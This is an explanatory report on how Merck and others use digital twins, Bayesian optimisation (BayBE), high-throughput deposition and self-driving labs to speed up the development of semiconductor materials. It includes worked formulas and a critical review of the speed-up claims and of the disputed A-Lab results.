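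A simulation of a molecule on a surface applies wherever the two meet, while a digital twin is tied to one process or machine, such as a single deposition chamber. The twin has to include things an atomic simulation leaves out, for example how the gas flows, how much cooler the edge of the wafer is than its centre, and how much residue has collected on the chamber walls.

To calibrate a twin, engineers start with equations that contain unknown values, such as the amount of film that grows per cycle. They run the chamber at several settings and adjust the values until the model reproduces the measured films. They then use the model to predict runs they kept out of the calibration. If those predictions are wrong, the model has probably only been fitted to the calibration runs.

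Updating works in a similar way. Suppose the twin of a chamber predicts growth of 0.100 nanometres per cycle, with an uncertainty of 0.004. A new film shows 0.094, with a measurement uncertainty of 0.002. A standard way of combining the two is

g_new = g_old + K (g_measured − g_old)

where K is the square of the twin's uncertainty divided by the sum of the squares of both uncertainties. Here K is 0.8, so the new estimate is 0.0952 nanometres. The twin moves most of the way towards the measurement because the measurement is more precise. For a film of 10 nanometres, the engineers now set 105 cycles instead of 100.

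Correcting a digital twin to match a measurement can hide the real cause of the mismatch. A film may be thinner than predicted because the wafer was too cold or because too little precursor reached it, and a single thickness measurement cannot show which. Engineers could repeat the run with a longer precursor pulse. If that restores the expected thickness, the original pulse probably left part of the surface uncovered. If the sensor is faulty and its readings drift, each update makes the twin less accurate.

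Applied Materials' *Semiconductor equipment and processes need digital twins* lists several uses for digital twins, including making different chambers produce matching results, diagnosing faults and predicting when a machine needs maintenance. Most of these uses come after a company has chosen its material. Applied Materials makes chip equipment and has an interest in promoting digital twins.

Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute developed IonTwin for ion implantation, in which a machine fires charged atoms into a wafer to change how well parts of it conduct electricity. DIGITIMES's *AI助攻半導體製程模擬參數僅需10秒 工研院IonTwin技術獲一線廠採用* (2026) reported that AI had cut the time needed to generate parameters for a process simulation from four or five hours to 10 seconds, and that a leading manufacturer had adopted the technology. 何 (2026), in *台灣研發奪9項全球百大科技研發獎 累積獲獎達112座*, gave almost the same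 times but described them as the computing time of the simulation itself. By either account, the step became at least 1,400 times faster.

That does not make development 1,400 times faster. If a round of experiments takes four weeks and includes one 4.5-hour simulation, removing the simulation shortens the round by less than 1%. The larger benefit comes from trying more settings on the computer. An engineer can now run about 1,600 simulations in the time one used to take, so they may need fewer test wafers if the fast simulations are accurate.

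Much less is public about the digital twin that Kuo lists among Merck's tools. Merck has not disclosed which process or machine the twin represents, which measurements update it, or how closely its predictions match results. In its paid article of November 2026, Merck described AI that analyzes sensor readings, process settings and test results together so engineers can see where production is drifting from its target. A twin needs this kind of data, but the example is about manufacturing existing products.

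Merck also advertises that it has cut the time for process changes from six months to six weeks. It does not credit a digital twin with that saving, though one could plausibly help by letting engineers try a change on the model before making it in the plant. The figure does not cover the search for new materials.

### Merck's supercomputer

Merck opened a supercomputer in Munich in November 2025 with the computer maker Lenovo and the data-centre operator Equinix, according to Merck's *High-Performance Computer Launched to Accelerate Research across Sectors* (2025). It serves all three of Merck's sectors, and its intended uses include developing semiconductor materials. Researchers can also use public cloud services when they need more capacity.

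Lenovo's *Merck KGaA, Darmstadt, Germany sparks new discoveries faster* names two types of server in the machine. One has conventional processors, which suit many established DFT programs, and the other has graphics processors, which are better for training and running neural networks. Neither company has published the number of servers, the machine's speed or the share of its time used for electronics, so outsiders cannot estimate how many candidates Merck can simulate.

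The supercomputer opened eight months before the DIGITIMES reports, which was long enough to start and finish a project lasting a few months, but not many such projects one after another. If the reduction is an average over many projects, most of them must have relied on older computers or cloud services for at least part of the work.

### From predicted to makeable materials

More computing power also produces longer lists of untested materials. The 380,000 materials that Merck described as existing only in theory came from GNoME, Google DeepMind's neural network for predicting new crystals, presented in November 2023. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystals, of which 380,000 should be stable. Beckmann (2024) wrote in *Material Intelligence* that the 380,000 would increase the number of known possible substances tenfold.

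"Stable" here means only that the crystal has a lower calculated energy than any mixture of competing known materials with the same overall composition. The calculation normally applies at absolute zero, and it does not include a way of making the crystal. A crystal can also last without being stable in this sense. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because the energy barrier to turning into graphite is so high.

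Beckmann expected that only a small number of the 380,000 materials could be produced. Some need elements that are too expensive, too rare or too hard to process, and others need a manufacturing process too complex for current laboratories. For the rest, he thought chemists would have to adjust the AI's recipe repeatedly. Beckmann was also presenting Merck as the company that could determine which materials could be made, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. His arguments are still sound, and they apply equally to Merck's own predictions.

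GNoME predicts solid crystals, which could be candidates for the finished film in a chip. But chemists also need suitable precursors to grow that film, and GNoME does not search for those.

Beckmann called even a small number of new materials "groundbreaking progress", but that number could still be large for a laboratory. If 1% of the 380,000 could be made, that would be 3,800 materials. A team that made and tested ten a week would need more than seven years to finish, so its choice of which to try first would matter a lot.

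## Choosing the next experiment with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing the next experiment, and it repeats the choice after every result. A program predicts how each untested option would turn out, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and then proposes the option with the largest potential gain. Merck's version, BayBE, is open source, so this step is much easier to examine than Elvis or the digital twins.

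Testing every option is rarely possible. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial for scientists, puts the number of adjustable variables in a typical materials problem at 5 to 15. Ten variables with five possible values each give almost 9.8 million combinations.

Many chemists change one variable at a time. They find the best temperature, keep it, and then look for the best pulse length. This can miss the best combination when the variables interact, because the best temperature for a short pulse may be poor for a long one. In classical design of experiments, engineers instead plan a set of combinations in advance and fit a simple equation to the results. *BayBE* (Fitzner, Šošić and colleagues, 2025), Merck's paper on the program, argues that such plans make little use of earlier data and cope badly with choices among many substances.

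### One round after another

Suppose a team wants to grow a molybdenum film with low electrical resistance. It lists the settings it can vary: 16 wafer temperatures, 20 lengths for the precursor pulse, 20 for the hydrogen pulse and 5 chamber pressures. These give 32,000 combinations, which form the search space. The team removes any that would damage the wafer or the equipment. It also decides how to judge each result, here with a film score between 0 and 1.

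The team then runs a few experiments, perhaps three to ten, spread over the search space. The program fits a surrogate model to the results. This is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the score of every other combination. A formula called the acquisition function combines each prediction and its uncertainty into one number, the value of trying that combination. The team tests the combination with the highest value and adds the result to the data, and the program fits the model again.

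The team stops when a film meets the specification, the budget runs out, or no remaining option offers a worthwhile gain.

### Predicting a result and its uncertainty

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar settings give similar results, and a function called the kernel sets how similar. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = v exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the settings x and x′, and v is the variance of the results before any experiment. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two settings can be before one result reveals little about the other.

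For a new option x, the Gaussian process predicts a mean μ and a variance s²:

μ(x) = m + kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k

Here y is the list of results so far, and m is the model's mean prediction before it has any data. The list k holds the kernel values between the new option and each past experiment, and the table K holds those between the past experiments. σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and the term σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, adds it to the diagonal of K.

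The predicted mean is therefore m plus a weighted sum of the differences between past results and m. Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on where the team has experimented, not on the results.

With a single noise-free experiment, the formulas become short enough to work out by hand. Suppose m is 0.5, the standard deviation before any data is 0.2 (so v is 0.04), and the length scale is 50 °C. The team grows one film at 350 °C, and it scores 0.70. If r is the kernel value divided by v, the prediction elsewhere is 0.5 + 0.2r, with a standard deviation of 0.2√(1 − r²):

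| Temperature | r | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 °C | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.000 |
| 360 °C | 0.98 | 0.696 | 0.040 |
| 400 °C | 0.61 | 0.621 | 0.159 |
| 450 °C | 0.14 | 0.527 | 0.198 |

At 450 °C the model's prediction is close to its starting assumption, because the one film provides little information about a temperature two length scales away.

The program estimates v, ℓ and σ from the results, usually by looking for the values that make those results most probable. After three or four experiments these estimates are rough, and so are the uncertainties calculated from them. With more data, the estimates themselves can be informative. For example, if each variable has its own length scale, a short one means that small changes in that variable matter.

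### Deciding which option to run

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which an option would beat the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero. Torresi and Friederich (2026), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, give a formula for it that is equivalent to

EI(x) = (μ − f) Φ(Z) + s φ(Z), with Z = (μ − f) / s

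where f is the best result so far. Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the bell curve at Z. The value rises with the predicted result and also with the uncertainty, so the program has a reason to explore.

Suppose the best film so far scores 0.78, and the team is considering two options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score, μ | 0.80 | 0.74 |
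| Standard deviation, s | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Z | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Chance of beating 0.78, Φ(Z) | 84% | 34% |
| Height of the bell curve, φ(Z) | 0.242 | 0.368 |
| Expected improvement | 0.0217 | 0.0230 |

The program proposes B, which will probably fail to beat the current best because its predicted score is lower. A will probably beat the current best, but only by a little. The expected improvements of A and B are close. If B's standard deviation were 0.09 instead of 0.10, its expected improvement would be 0.0194 and the program would propose A. A poor estimate of the uncertainty can therefore lead the team to run the wrong experiment.

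Another rule, probability of improvement, uses only the chance of beating the current best and would choose A. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ActMOF*, compared the two rules on a computer model of how a porous crystal forms, built from 95 real syntheses. Without measurement noise, the rules performed about equally well. Real measurements of this crystal vary by about 30% when someone reloads and remeasures the same sample. Adding noise to the simulation lowered the final best score by 8.8% for probability of improvement and by only 0.3% for expected improvement. One likely reason is that probability of improvement counts any gain, however small, as a success, so chance differences can easily lead to poor choices.

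Many laboratories run several experiments at once. The program then has to propose experiments that differ enough to be worth running together, since testing eight nearly identical films would provide little more information than testing one.

### What BayBE adds

Merck created BayBE by merging two internal Bayesian optimisation projects, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Accelerating Discovery*. Staff from all three of the company's business sectors built it.

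When Merck KGaA released the program in December 2023, it named three internal uses: a tool that selects ingredients to make protein drugs less viscous, an experiment planner open to every Merck employee, and an automated chemistry laboratory in the life science business. None is specifically for semiconductor materials, though the electronics researchers could also use the planner.

The paper followed in May 2025 in the journal *Digital Discovery*, which gave its ten authors an Outstanding Early Career Research Award for that year. The award recognises useful software and is not evidence of how fast Merck develops materials. Universities and other chemical and pharmaceutical companies now use BayBE.

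A Gaussian process needs a distance between options, which is easy to define for temperatures but not for solvents or ligands. The simplest solution is one-hot encoding, which represents each substance as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. Methanol becomes (1, 0, 0), ethanol (0, 1, 0) and hexane (0, 0, 1). All three are then equally far apart, so a good result with methanol raises the predictions for ethanol and hexane by the same amount, even though ethanol is chemically more similar to methanol.

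A chemical encoding describes each substance by its properties. On invented scales for polarity and size, methanol might be (0.8, 0.2), ethanol (0.7, 0.3) and hexane (0.0, 0.7). With a length scale of 0.3, the kernel gives methanol and ethanol a correlation of about 0.9, and methanol and hexane less than 0.01. BayBE can calculate many such descriptors from a molecule's structure and leaves out those that largely duplicate ones already selected.

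Users can also supply their own numerical descriptors. This could matter for precursors, because standard descriptors mainly suit small organic molecules, not metal compounds. A team could describe each candidate by its calculated adsorption energy and reaction barrier, and so use the simulations to choose experiments as well as to make the shortlist.

BayBE can combine variables that take any value in a range, such as temperature, with choices from a fixed list, such as the precursors a team has, in one search.

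A film needs both low resistance and high purity, but the settings that improve one may harm the other. BayBE can combine these targets into a single desirability score. Suppose one film scores 0.9 for resistance and 0.4 for purity, and another scores 0.65 for both. Both films average 0.65, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.60 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so scoring by the geometric mean penalises a serious weakness in either target. Alternatively, BayBE can look for the Pareto front, the set of options where no target can improve unless another gets worse, and the team can then choose among them.

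**Transfer learning.** Teams often repeat similar work, for example when they move a process to a new chamber. BayBE's *Transfer Learning*, a page of the user guide, has an example with data from three reactors and new experiments in only one of them. The program multiplies the ordinary kernel by a second one that describes how closely the tasks are related:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k(x, x′) × c(t, t′)

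Here t and t′ are the tasks, such as the old and new chambers. Suppose the film that scored 0.70 at 350 °C came from the old chamber. If the chambers have a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts 0.68 for the same temperature in the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.09. If the correlation is 0.3, it predicts 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.19, close to what it would predict without the old film. The program has to estimate the correlation from the data, which is hard at the start because it has few results from the new chamber.

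### The experiments in the 2025 paper

Fitzner and colleagues tested these features by backtesting, which means replaying a search on existing data. When the program proposes an experiment, the computer looks up the recorded result, so researchers can repeat the search hundreds of times from different starting points and average the outcomes.

The main dataset came from a 2021 study by Benjamin Shields and colleagues, who measured the yield of one organic reaction under all 1,728 combinations of the chosen bases, ligands, solvents, temperatures and concentrations. Fitzner and colleagues ran 100 searches with each encoding. With a set of chemical descriptors called Mordred, the average search reached a 90% yield after 16 experiments, 57% fewer than the 37 needed with one-hot encoding. Descriptors from the program RDKit did about as well as Mordred. Encodings that record which fragments a molecule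 contains did worse than both sets of descriptors but better than one-hot encoding.

The second test used California house prices to show that custom encodings also work outside chemistry. The program had to find the postal code with the most expensive houses. Given each code's latitude and longitude, it needed 12 attempts on average to find a value of 4.5 on a scale with a maximum of 5. With one-hot encoding, it needed 23. That is 48% fewer attempts with the coordinates, slightly below the "at least 50%" in the paper's summary.

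To test transfer learning, Fitzner and colleagues reused the reaction data and treated its three temperatures as three laboratories. The program searched for the best yield at 105 °C with varying amounts of data from 90 °C and 120 °C. Even a small amount of this data clearly improved the search, especially in the first experiments. Giving the model the actual temperatures worked slightly better than having it estimate how the "laboratories" were related. *Supporting Information for BayBE* (2025) reports the same test for the other temperatures and for the three concentrations. The conditions were favourable because the yields at 90 °C and 120 °C had correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 with those at 105 °C, and results from two real laboratories may agree much less.

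The last test was of a rule for when to stop searching. The team first removed all results above 80% yield, so that the program could not simply stop near 100%. The rule ended a search once fewer than half of the remaining options had an expected improvement of at least 0.5 percentage points. All five searches it stopped had already found the best available yield. However, five searches is a small sample, and the paper does not establish that the same thresholds would suit other problems.

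All the authors worked for Merck when they produced the results, but they published the code and data, so others can repeat every test. None of the tests involved a semiconductor material, which is a more important limitation. Backtesting also avoids some difficulties of a real laboratory, since every proposed reaction has a recorded result and a good answer is certain to be in the table.

### Fifty percent fewer than what?

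According to the paper's summary, BayBE's features can cut the average number of experiments by at least 50% compared with "default implementations such as one-hot encoding". This compares two ways of setting up an optimiser, so it does not measure how many experiments BayBE would save a chemist who works without one.

The difference is large because one-hot encoding is a weak baseline. In the reaction test, it was at times worse than choosing experiments at random. It ignores chemical similarity, whereas chemists know that methanol resembles ethanol more than hexane. BayBE needed 16 experiments to reach a 90% yield, which was 57% fewer than with one-hot encoding. The saving would be 20% over a chemist who needed 20 experiments and 73% over one who needed 60. Fitzner and colleagues did not include chemists in their comparison, so the paper supports neither figure.

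The summary also claims that cost and time fall by the same factor as the number of experiments. This is roughly true when a laboratory runs experiments one after another and each takes equally long. But a laboratory that can run 40 at once would finish either 16 or 37 in a single round, so running fewer would save material but no time.

### Tests by other groups

Shields and colleagues compared their optimiser, EDBO, with chemists on the same reaction. They turned their data into a game for 50 expert chemists and ran EDBO 50 times. The players chose five experiments per "workday" and had 20 workdays (*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future*, 2025).

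*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions. None of the chemists found them. This is good evidence that such programs can beat experts at choosing reaction conditions. It also suggests that a team with time for only five experiments may do better to let its chemists choose them.

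Adesiji and colleagues also reviewed 42 studies of laboratories in which software selects the experiments. They calculated an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the optimiser needs

The median speed-up was 6 times, ranging from 1.3 to 100, and it tended to rise with the number of variables. However, most studies compared the optimiser with random search, and few chemists choose experiments at random. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 attempts and the optimiser needed ten, a speed-up of only 1.3 times. This result is hard to generalise because the search had a single variable, and people do best with just one.

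The factor also depends on the performance level at which the researchers compare the methods. For one set of mechanical structures, it was 18 at the reference method's best result and 56 at the optimiser's. A company could truthfully quote either number.

Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, compared ten methods on 14 tasks from real experiments, including battery electrolytes, printed plastics and solar cell materials. For each task, they trained a model on the laboratory data and used its predictions in place of new experiments. After 110 of these simulated experiments, random search fell short of the best known result by 20% of the range between the best and worst results. Two methods that combined a Gaussian process with a form of expected improvement, as BayBE does, fell short by 7% to 8%, and the best method, HEBO, by 6%.

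Xie and colleagues then repeated the comparison using only conditions that someone had measured. HEBO fell from the leading group to sixth place, while the two Gaussian process methods stayed in the top three. Xie and colleagues did not test BayBE, but their results suggest that its basic approach is sound and that no single method is always best.

Language models are a possible alternative to Gaussian processes. In the crystal study by Sheng and colleagues, language models that proposed experiments on their own, including GPT-5.5, did worse than Gaussian processes. A combination of the two matched the best Gaussian processes. Newer language models may do better.

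The claim that chemical encodings are an easy improvement has less support. In *The Catechol Benchmark*, Boyne, Campos and colleagues (2025) measured a reaction under 1,227 conditions with 24 solvents and tried to predict the yield. A Gaussian process that ignored the solvent had a mean squared error of 0.011. Three of the four encodings raised the error to between 0.013 and 0.016. The fourth, which used measured solvent properties, only matched the simple model, although it was better on the experiments with a single solvent. With this encoding, an optimiser usually found the best conditions after about 20 experiments, far faster than random search. Descriptors thus help when they capture what matters in a particular reaction, but a user can't assume that any chemical encoding will help.

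Müller, Bai and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of BayBE on real equipment in *La Agente Óptima*. They built a language-model agent that sets up and supervises optimisation, using BayBE by default. Müller and a co-author who works at Merck helped write the BayBE paper, so the study is not fully independent. On an automated chemistry system, the agent's search reached a 58.8% yield in 23 experiments. An earlier human-directed search, also using Bayesian optimisation, reached 70.9% in 50 experiments.

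The agent used less than half as many experiments as the human-directed search but got a worse yield. Even at equal spending on consumables, the human-directed search had the higher yield, at 63.9%. The agent's best conditions did use much less reagent. The saving in experiments means little because the two methods did not reach the same result.

### Setting up a search and what can spoil it

The first decision is what to include in the search space. The program cannot propose anything outside it, so a space that is too small may not contain a good answer. Müller and colleagues had their agent look for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. Its closest result was 67.8°, with as much ethanol as the equipment allowed, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach the target. A best result at the edge of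 the allowed range is a typical sign that the search space is too small, and the remedy is to widen the range or add another ingredient.

A search space can also contain many useless options. When the same agent searched for porous crystals, it first treated their building blocks as independent choices, which gave 2,800 combinations. Only 420 could form a crystal. The agent rebuilt the search space from compatible combinations and kept the earlier results. A team looking for precursors could face the same problem if it combined metals and ligands without checking which can bond.

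Noise, the random variation between identical experiments, can lead the program to choose its next experiments based on a lucky measurement. Running each experiment four times and averaging the results halves the random error, but leaves fewer runs for testing other candidates. A common compromise is to repeat only the best candidates. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed when only a narrow range of settings gave good results.

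A failed measurement does more harm if it is recorded as a bad result. In the droplet search, the software first entered every failure as 180°, the worst possible value. One proposed mixture contained 60% ethanol, which the equipment could not prepare. After the false 180°, the next eight proposals all stayed below 20% ethanol, although the better mixtures contained more. Later, a light moved slightly and the camera failed to measure two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results at that time. The software entered 180° for both. The agent eventually found the mistake and started a new search that excluded failed measurements, and its next five experiments all worked.

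A precursor team has to make the same distinction. If a film fails to grow because the molecule does not react, that is a real result and the program should use it, but if a valve was stuck, the team should repeat the run. If the optimiser suddenly moves away from a promising region after one bad result, the team has reason to check the equipment log.

*When Less is More* (Weichert, Ernis and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where extra knowledge made an optimiser perform worse than engineers using classical design of experiments. The engineers wanted a partly recycled plastic for food packaging that was stiff and tough enough and flowed at a certain rate when melted. They made 25 mixtures in three batches, and two of the mixtures met the requirements for stiffness and toughness.

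The researchers then gave an optimiser the same number of experiments, along with 50 earlier results and information from the ingredients' data sheets. This turned a four-ingredient recipe into a problem with 11 variables. None of the earlier plastics had been both stiff and tough enough. The first attempt produced no usable proposal, and two modified versions each reached the required toughness only once.

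The optimiser did much better when the researchers removed the old data and described each mixture only by its four proportions. Ten of its mixtures then met both requirements, compared with the engineers' two. Its best melt flow was 6.13 grams per ten minutes, slightly further from the target of 10 than the engineers' 6.65. The optimiser's results came from a model of the engineers' 25 experiments rather than tests on new plastic, which weakens the comparison.

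Old data can also help a great deal. Sheng and colleagues used their 95 syntheses, including 28 that had given no product, to choose the starting experiments for six related crystals. All six searches produced crystals within 12 experiments. For one of the crystals, the best score rose by only 23% after the first three experiments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from a good starting point. This is another reason to record failed experiments. Allec and Ziatdinov (2025) also found, in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*, that training a model on calculated data first can speed up its learning from experiments.

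Whether old data help may depend on the model. When Boyne and colleagues added 283 experiments on a related reaction to part of their data, the error of their Gaussian process fell from 0.030 to 0.020, but the error of a neural network rose from 0.027 to 0.031. A team can check whether old data help its own model by fitting it with and without them and comparing both sets of predictions with the first new results.

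An optimiser improves only what the team asks it to improve. In the chemistry search by Müller and colleagues, the agent at first aimed for a high yield while using little reagent and light. When the operator told it to consider only the yield, the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, but the score for economical use fell from 82.5 to 74.4. The operator dropped the second goal deliberately, but the same thing happens when a team forgets to include a requirement.

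Suppose the molybdenum team optimises only the resistance of its film, and the program chooses a precursor pulse two seconds longer than usual. A film that takes 100 cycles then needs an extra 200 seconds per wafer. A chip maker may reject the process as too slow, however good the film is. The team could avoid this by making process time a second target or setting an upper limit on it, but it has to know before the search begins what the customer will accept.

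Some requirements take too long to test in every round, such as whether a precursor survives months in its container or whether a finished chip works. Torresi and Friederich developed a method that uses quicker measurements from earlier stages to decide which samples should go on to the slow final test. In simulations and on past chemical data, it found better solutions sooner than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. For a film, the early measurement could be its thickness or purity, provided that this helps predict how the chip will perform.

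## Making, testing and qualifying the material

Software can propose a new precursor in seconds. A chemist then has to make it, and the team has to grow films with it and measure them before the software can learn from the results. High-throughput equipment and laboratory robots speed up parts of this work. They help much less with the later stages, in which Merck scales up production from a few grams to a reliable supply and a chip maker decides whether to use the material.

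### Making and purifying a precursor

Chemists make many precursors from a metal chloride and a salt of the wanted ligand, L. For a metal M with room for four ligands, a typical reaction is

MCl₄ + 4 LiL → ML₄ + 4 LiCl

The chemist mixes the two in a solvent, filters off the solid lithium chloride and evaporates the solvent. Many precursors react with air or moisture, so the chemist works in sealed glassware or a glovebox, a closed cabinet of inert gas with built-in gloves. If the ligand is also new, the chemist has to make it first, which can add several reactions.

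The raw product is far too impure for a chip. Chemists usually purify liquids by distillation and solids by sublimation, heating the solid at low pressure so that it turns to vapour and collects on a cold surface. Impurities that evaporate less easily stay behind. If each pass removes 90% of a metal impurity and loses 15% of the product, three passes cut the impurity from 10,000 parts per billion to 10 but leave only 61% of the product. If an impurity evaporates as easily as the product, sublimation cannot remove it, and the chemist may have to change the synthesis.

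To check evaporation, the chemist heats a few milligrams of the precursor on a sensitive balance. A good precursor evaporates almost completely, while a large residue suggests that the molecule broke down.

A precursor may also have to survive for months in a heated container. Chemists shorten the stability test by storing samples at a higher temperature and using the Arrhenius equation to calculate the equivalent time at the container's temperature. If the breakdown reaction has an energy barrier of 1.2 eV, 6.6 days at 120 °C are equivalent to a year at 80 °C. But if the barrier is 0.9 eV, the same test covers only about four and a half months. Chemists can determine the barrier by testing at several temperatures, though tests at the lowest temperatures still take time.

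### Growing and measuring test films

The team uses the first films to test whether the precursor stops attaching once the surface is full, as atomic layer deposition requires. They lengthen the precursor pulse from film to film and measure the growth per cycle, which should level off. If growth per cycle keeps rising, the precursor is probably breaking down on the hot surface and piling up. With six pulse lengths at each of four temperatures, this check alone takes 24 films.

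Engineers often measure a film's thickness by reflecting polarised light off it and calculating the thickness from the change in polarisation. For metal films too opaque for this, they can use X-rays.

For electrical resistance, they press four needles in a row onto the film. The outer two carry a current I, and the inner two measure the voltage V, which keeps the resistance of the contacts out of the result. For a large, thin film of thickness t, the resistivity is

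ρ = (π / ln 2) × (V / I) × t

If a current of 1 milliampere produces 4.4 millivolts on a 10-nanometre molybdenum film, the film's resistivity is about 20 microohm-centimetres, compared with about 5.3 for bulk molybdenum. Some of the difference is unavoidable because electrons scatter off the surfaces of such a thin film, and some may come from impurities.

An instrument finds the impurities by knocking atoms out of the film with an ion beam and sorting them by mass. In a film made from MoO₂Cl₂, the team would look for leftover chlorine and oxygen. The measurement may take an hour, but the sample may wait days for the instrument.

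### Many experiments on one wafer

Merck bought Intermolecular, of San Jose, California, in 2019. Intermolecular's equipment runs separate experiments on small areas of a wafer. In a presentation on using it for memory chips, Weling (2016) showed how this works for sputtering, a method that knocks atoms off a solid target so they land on the wafer. A plate with an opening exposes one spot at a time. One to five sources deposit material there, while shutters keep them from contaminating each other. The wafer then moves, and the next spot gets a different composition.

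Intermolecular advertises that it can run 30 experiments on one 300-millimetre wafer, compared with one in a conventional factory. It has used the method to screen materials for selectors, the switches that control access to memory cells, and lists more than 2,500 experiments on one family of compounds. The team first measures each material's composition, crystal structure, resistivity and stability when heated. It can then build small devices and test how much current leaks through them and how many switching cycles they survive.

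The equipment can also deposit from several sources at once without isolating the spots. Sigma-Aldrich's *combinatorial materials science* explains that sources in different positions produce a film whose composition varies from place to place. A single film can thus cover a range of mixtures. Merck KGaA says its version can handle up to ten elements.

Neither sputtering method needs a precursor, so the figure of 30 experiments per wafer does not apply to precursor development. For atomic layer deposition, Merck KGaA offers a reactor that runs four processes at once in different regions of one wafer. Assuming the four regions share a temperature, the 24 films in the earlier example would take eight runs, two at each temperature. That is a useful reduction in runs, but the precursor still has to be made separately.

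Running more experiments per wafer does not shorten the work by the same factor. Semiconductor Digest described a project to smooth copper surfaces in which a laboratory ran 1,320 experiments on 16 wafers, or more than 80 per wafer, in 3.5 weeks. Conventional methods were estimated to take more than six months, which would make the project at least seven times faster, but nobody ran the conventional version. The project improved a liquid formulation and its process rather than finding a new molecule.

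Experiments on small spots can miss problems that appear in a full device. Semiconductor Digest also described a search for memory alloys that first compared up to 40 on a single wafer, then tested only a few in arrays of 1,000 or more memory cells. The arrays showed whether the alloys were reliable and compatible with the rest of the manufacturing process.

High-throughput equipment is also much older than Merck's 2026 claim. Speakers at the 2013 symposium of AVS, a scientific society for surface and thin-film research, said in their abstract that Intermolecular's platform could speed up research on atomic layer deposition by 10 to 100 times. In *AI enables co-optimisation of devices and materials* (Silicon Semiconductor, 2025), Vijay Narasimhan of EMD Electronics described combining AI with Intermolecular's tools. If Merck's old figure of two to three years comes from projects without this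 equipment, some of the time saved is due to the equipment, not AI.

### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory goes further by connecting the steps, with robots preparing and measuring each sample and software using the result to choose the next one. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) announced such a laboratory, the Energy Materials Acceleration Platform (E-MAP), in Bauer's *Self-Driving Lab Speeds Up Materials Development* (2026). E-MAP is meant to investigate thousands of material variants for thin-film solar cells and other devices that convert between light and electricity, according to *Automated Lab Speeds Up Material Development*. KIT's *Materials Discovery* explains that a glovebox system encloses the equipment, which protects sensitive materials and keeps conditions the same across experiments.

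The review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* gives a daily rate, rather than only a number of variants, for a similar laboratory called AMANDA. One of its production lines makes and tests thin-film devices from solutions, at first mainly organic solar cells. It can handle an estimated 216 devices per workday, or about one every two minutes over eight hours.

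However, each device takes much longer than two minutes, because many are in progress at once:

experiments in progress = experiments finished per day × days per experiment

If a laboratory finishes 20 films a day and each film takes three days, it has 60 in progress at any time. Anyone who needs one result before choosing the next film still waits three days. Automation shortens that wait only if it removes idle time, for example by measuring a film at 2 a.m. instead of leaving it in the chamber until morning.

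Robots at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California work through the night. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, published in 2026, put the lab's pace at about 100 times that of a human researcher. When the robots can't recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, thinks faster results also help the researchers, who lose interest in a question if they have to wait three months for the answer.

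### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab is also the best-known automated laboratory whose results other scientists disputed. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first long run. The researchers originally claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, at 21 experiments a day (Chemistry World, 2024).

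The targets came from databases of calculated crystals, including one from Google DeepMind. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five combinations of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up 50% or less of the product, another program used the observed reactions and calculated energies to suggest a better recipe.

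The dispute was mainly about how the software interpreted the X-ray measurements. Regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, which follow from Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and 2θ is the angle by which the beam changes direction. The result is a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture of crystals would give, then adjusts the crystals' dimensions and proportions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Different crystals can have nearly identical patterns, so a good match does not prove that the proposed mixture is right.

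Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that they counted as claimed full successes:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern was a very poor match | 18 |
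| The structure used in the analysis was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

The most common problem involved disordered crystals, in which two metals share the same positions at random instead of each having its own, as in an ordered crystal. The databases contained only ordered crystals, whose properties are easier to calculate, so a known disordered material could appear in them as a new, ordered one.

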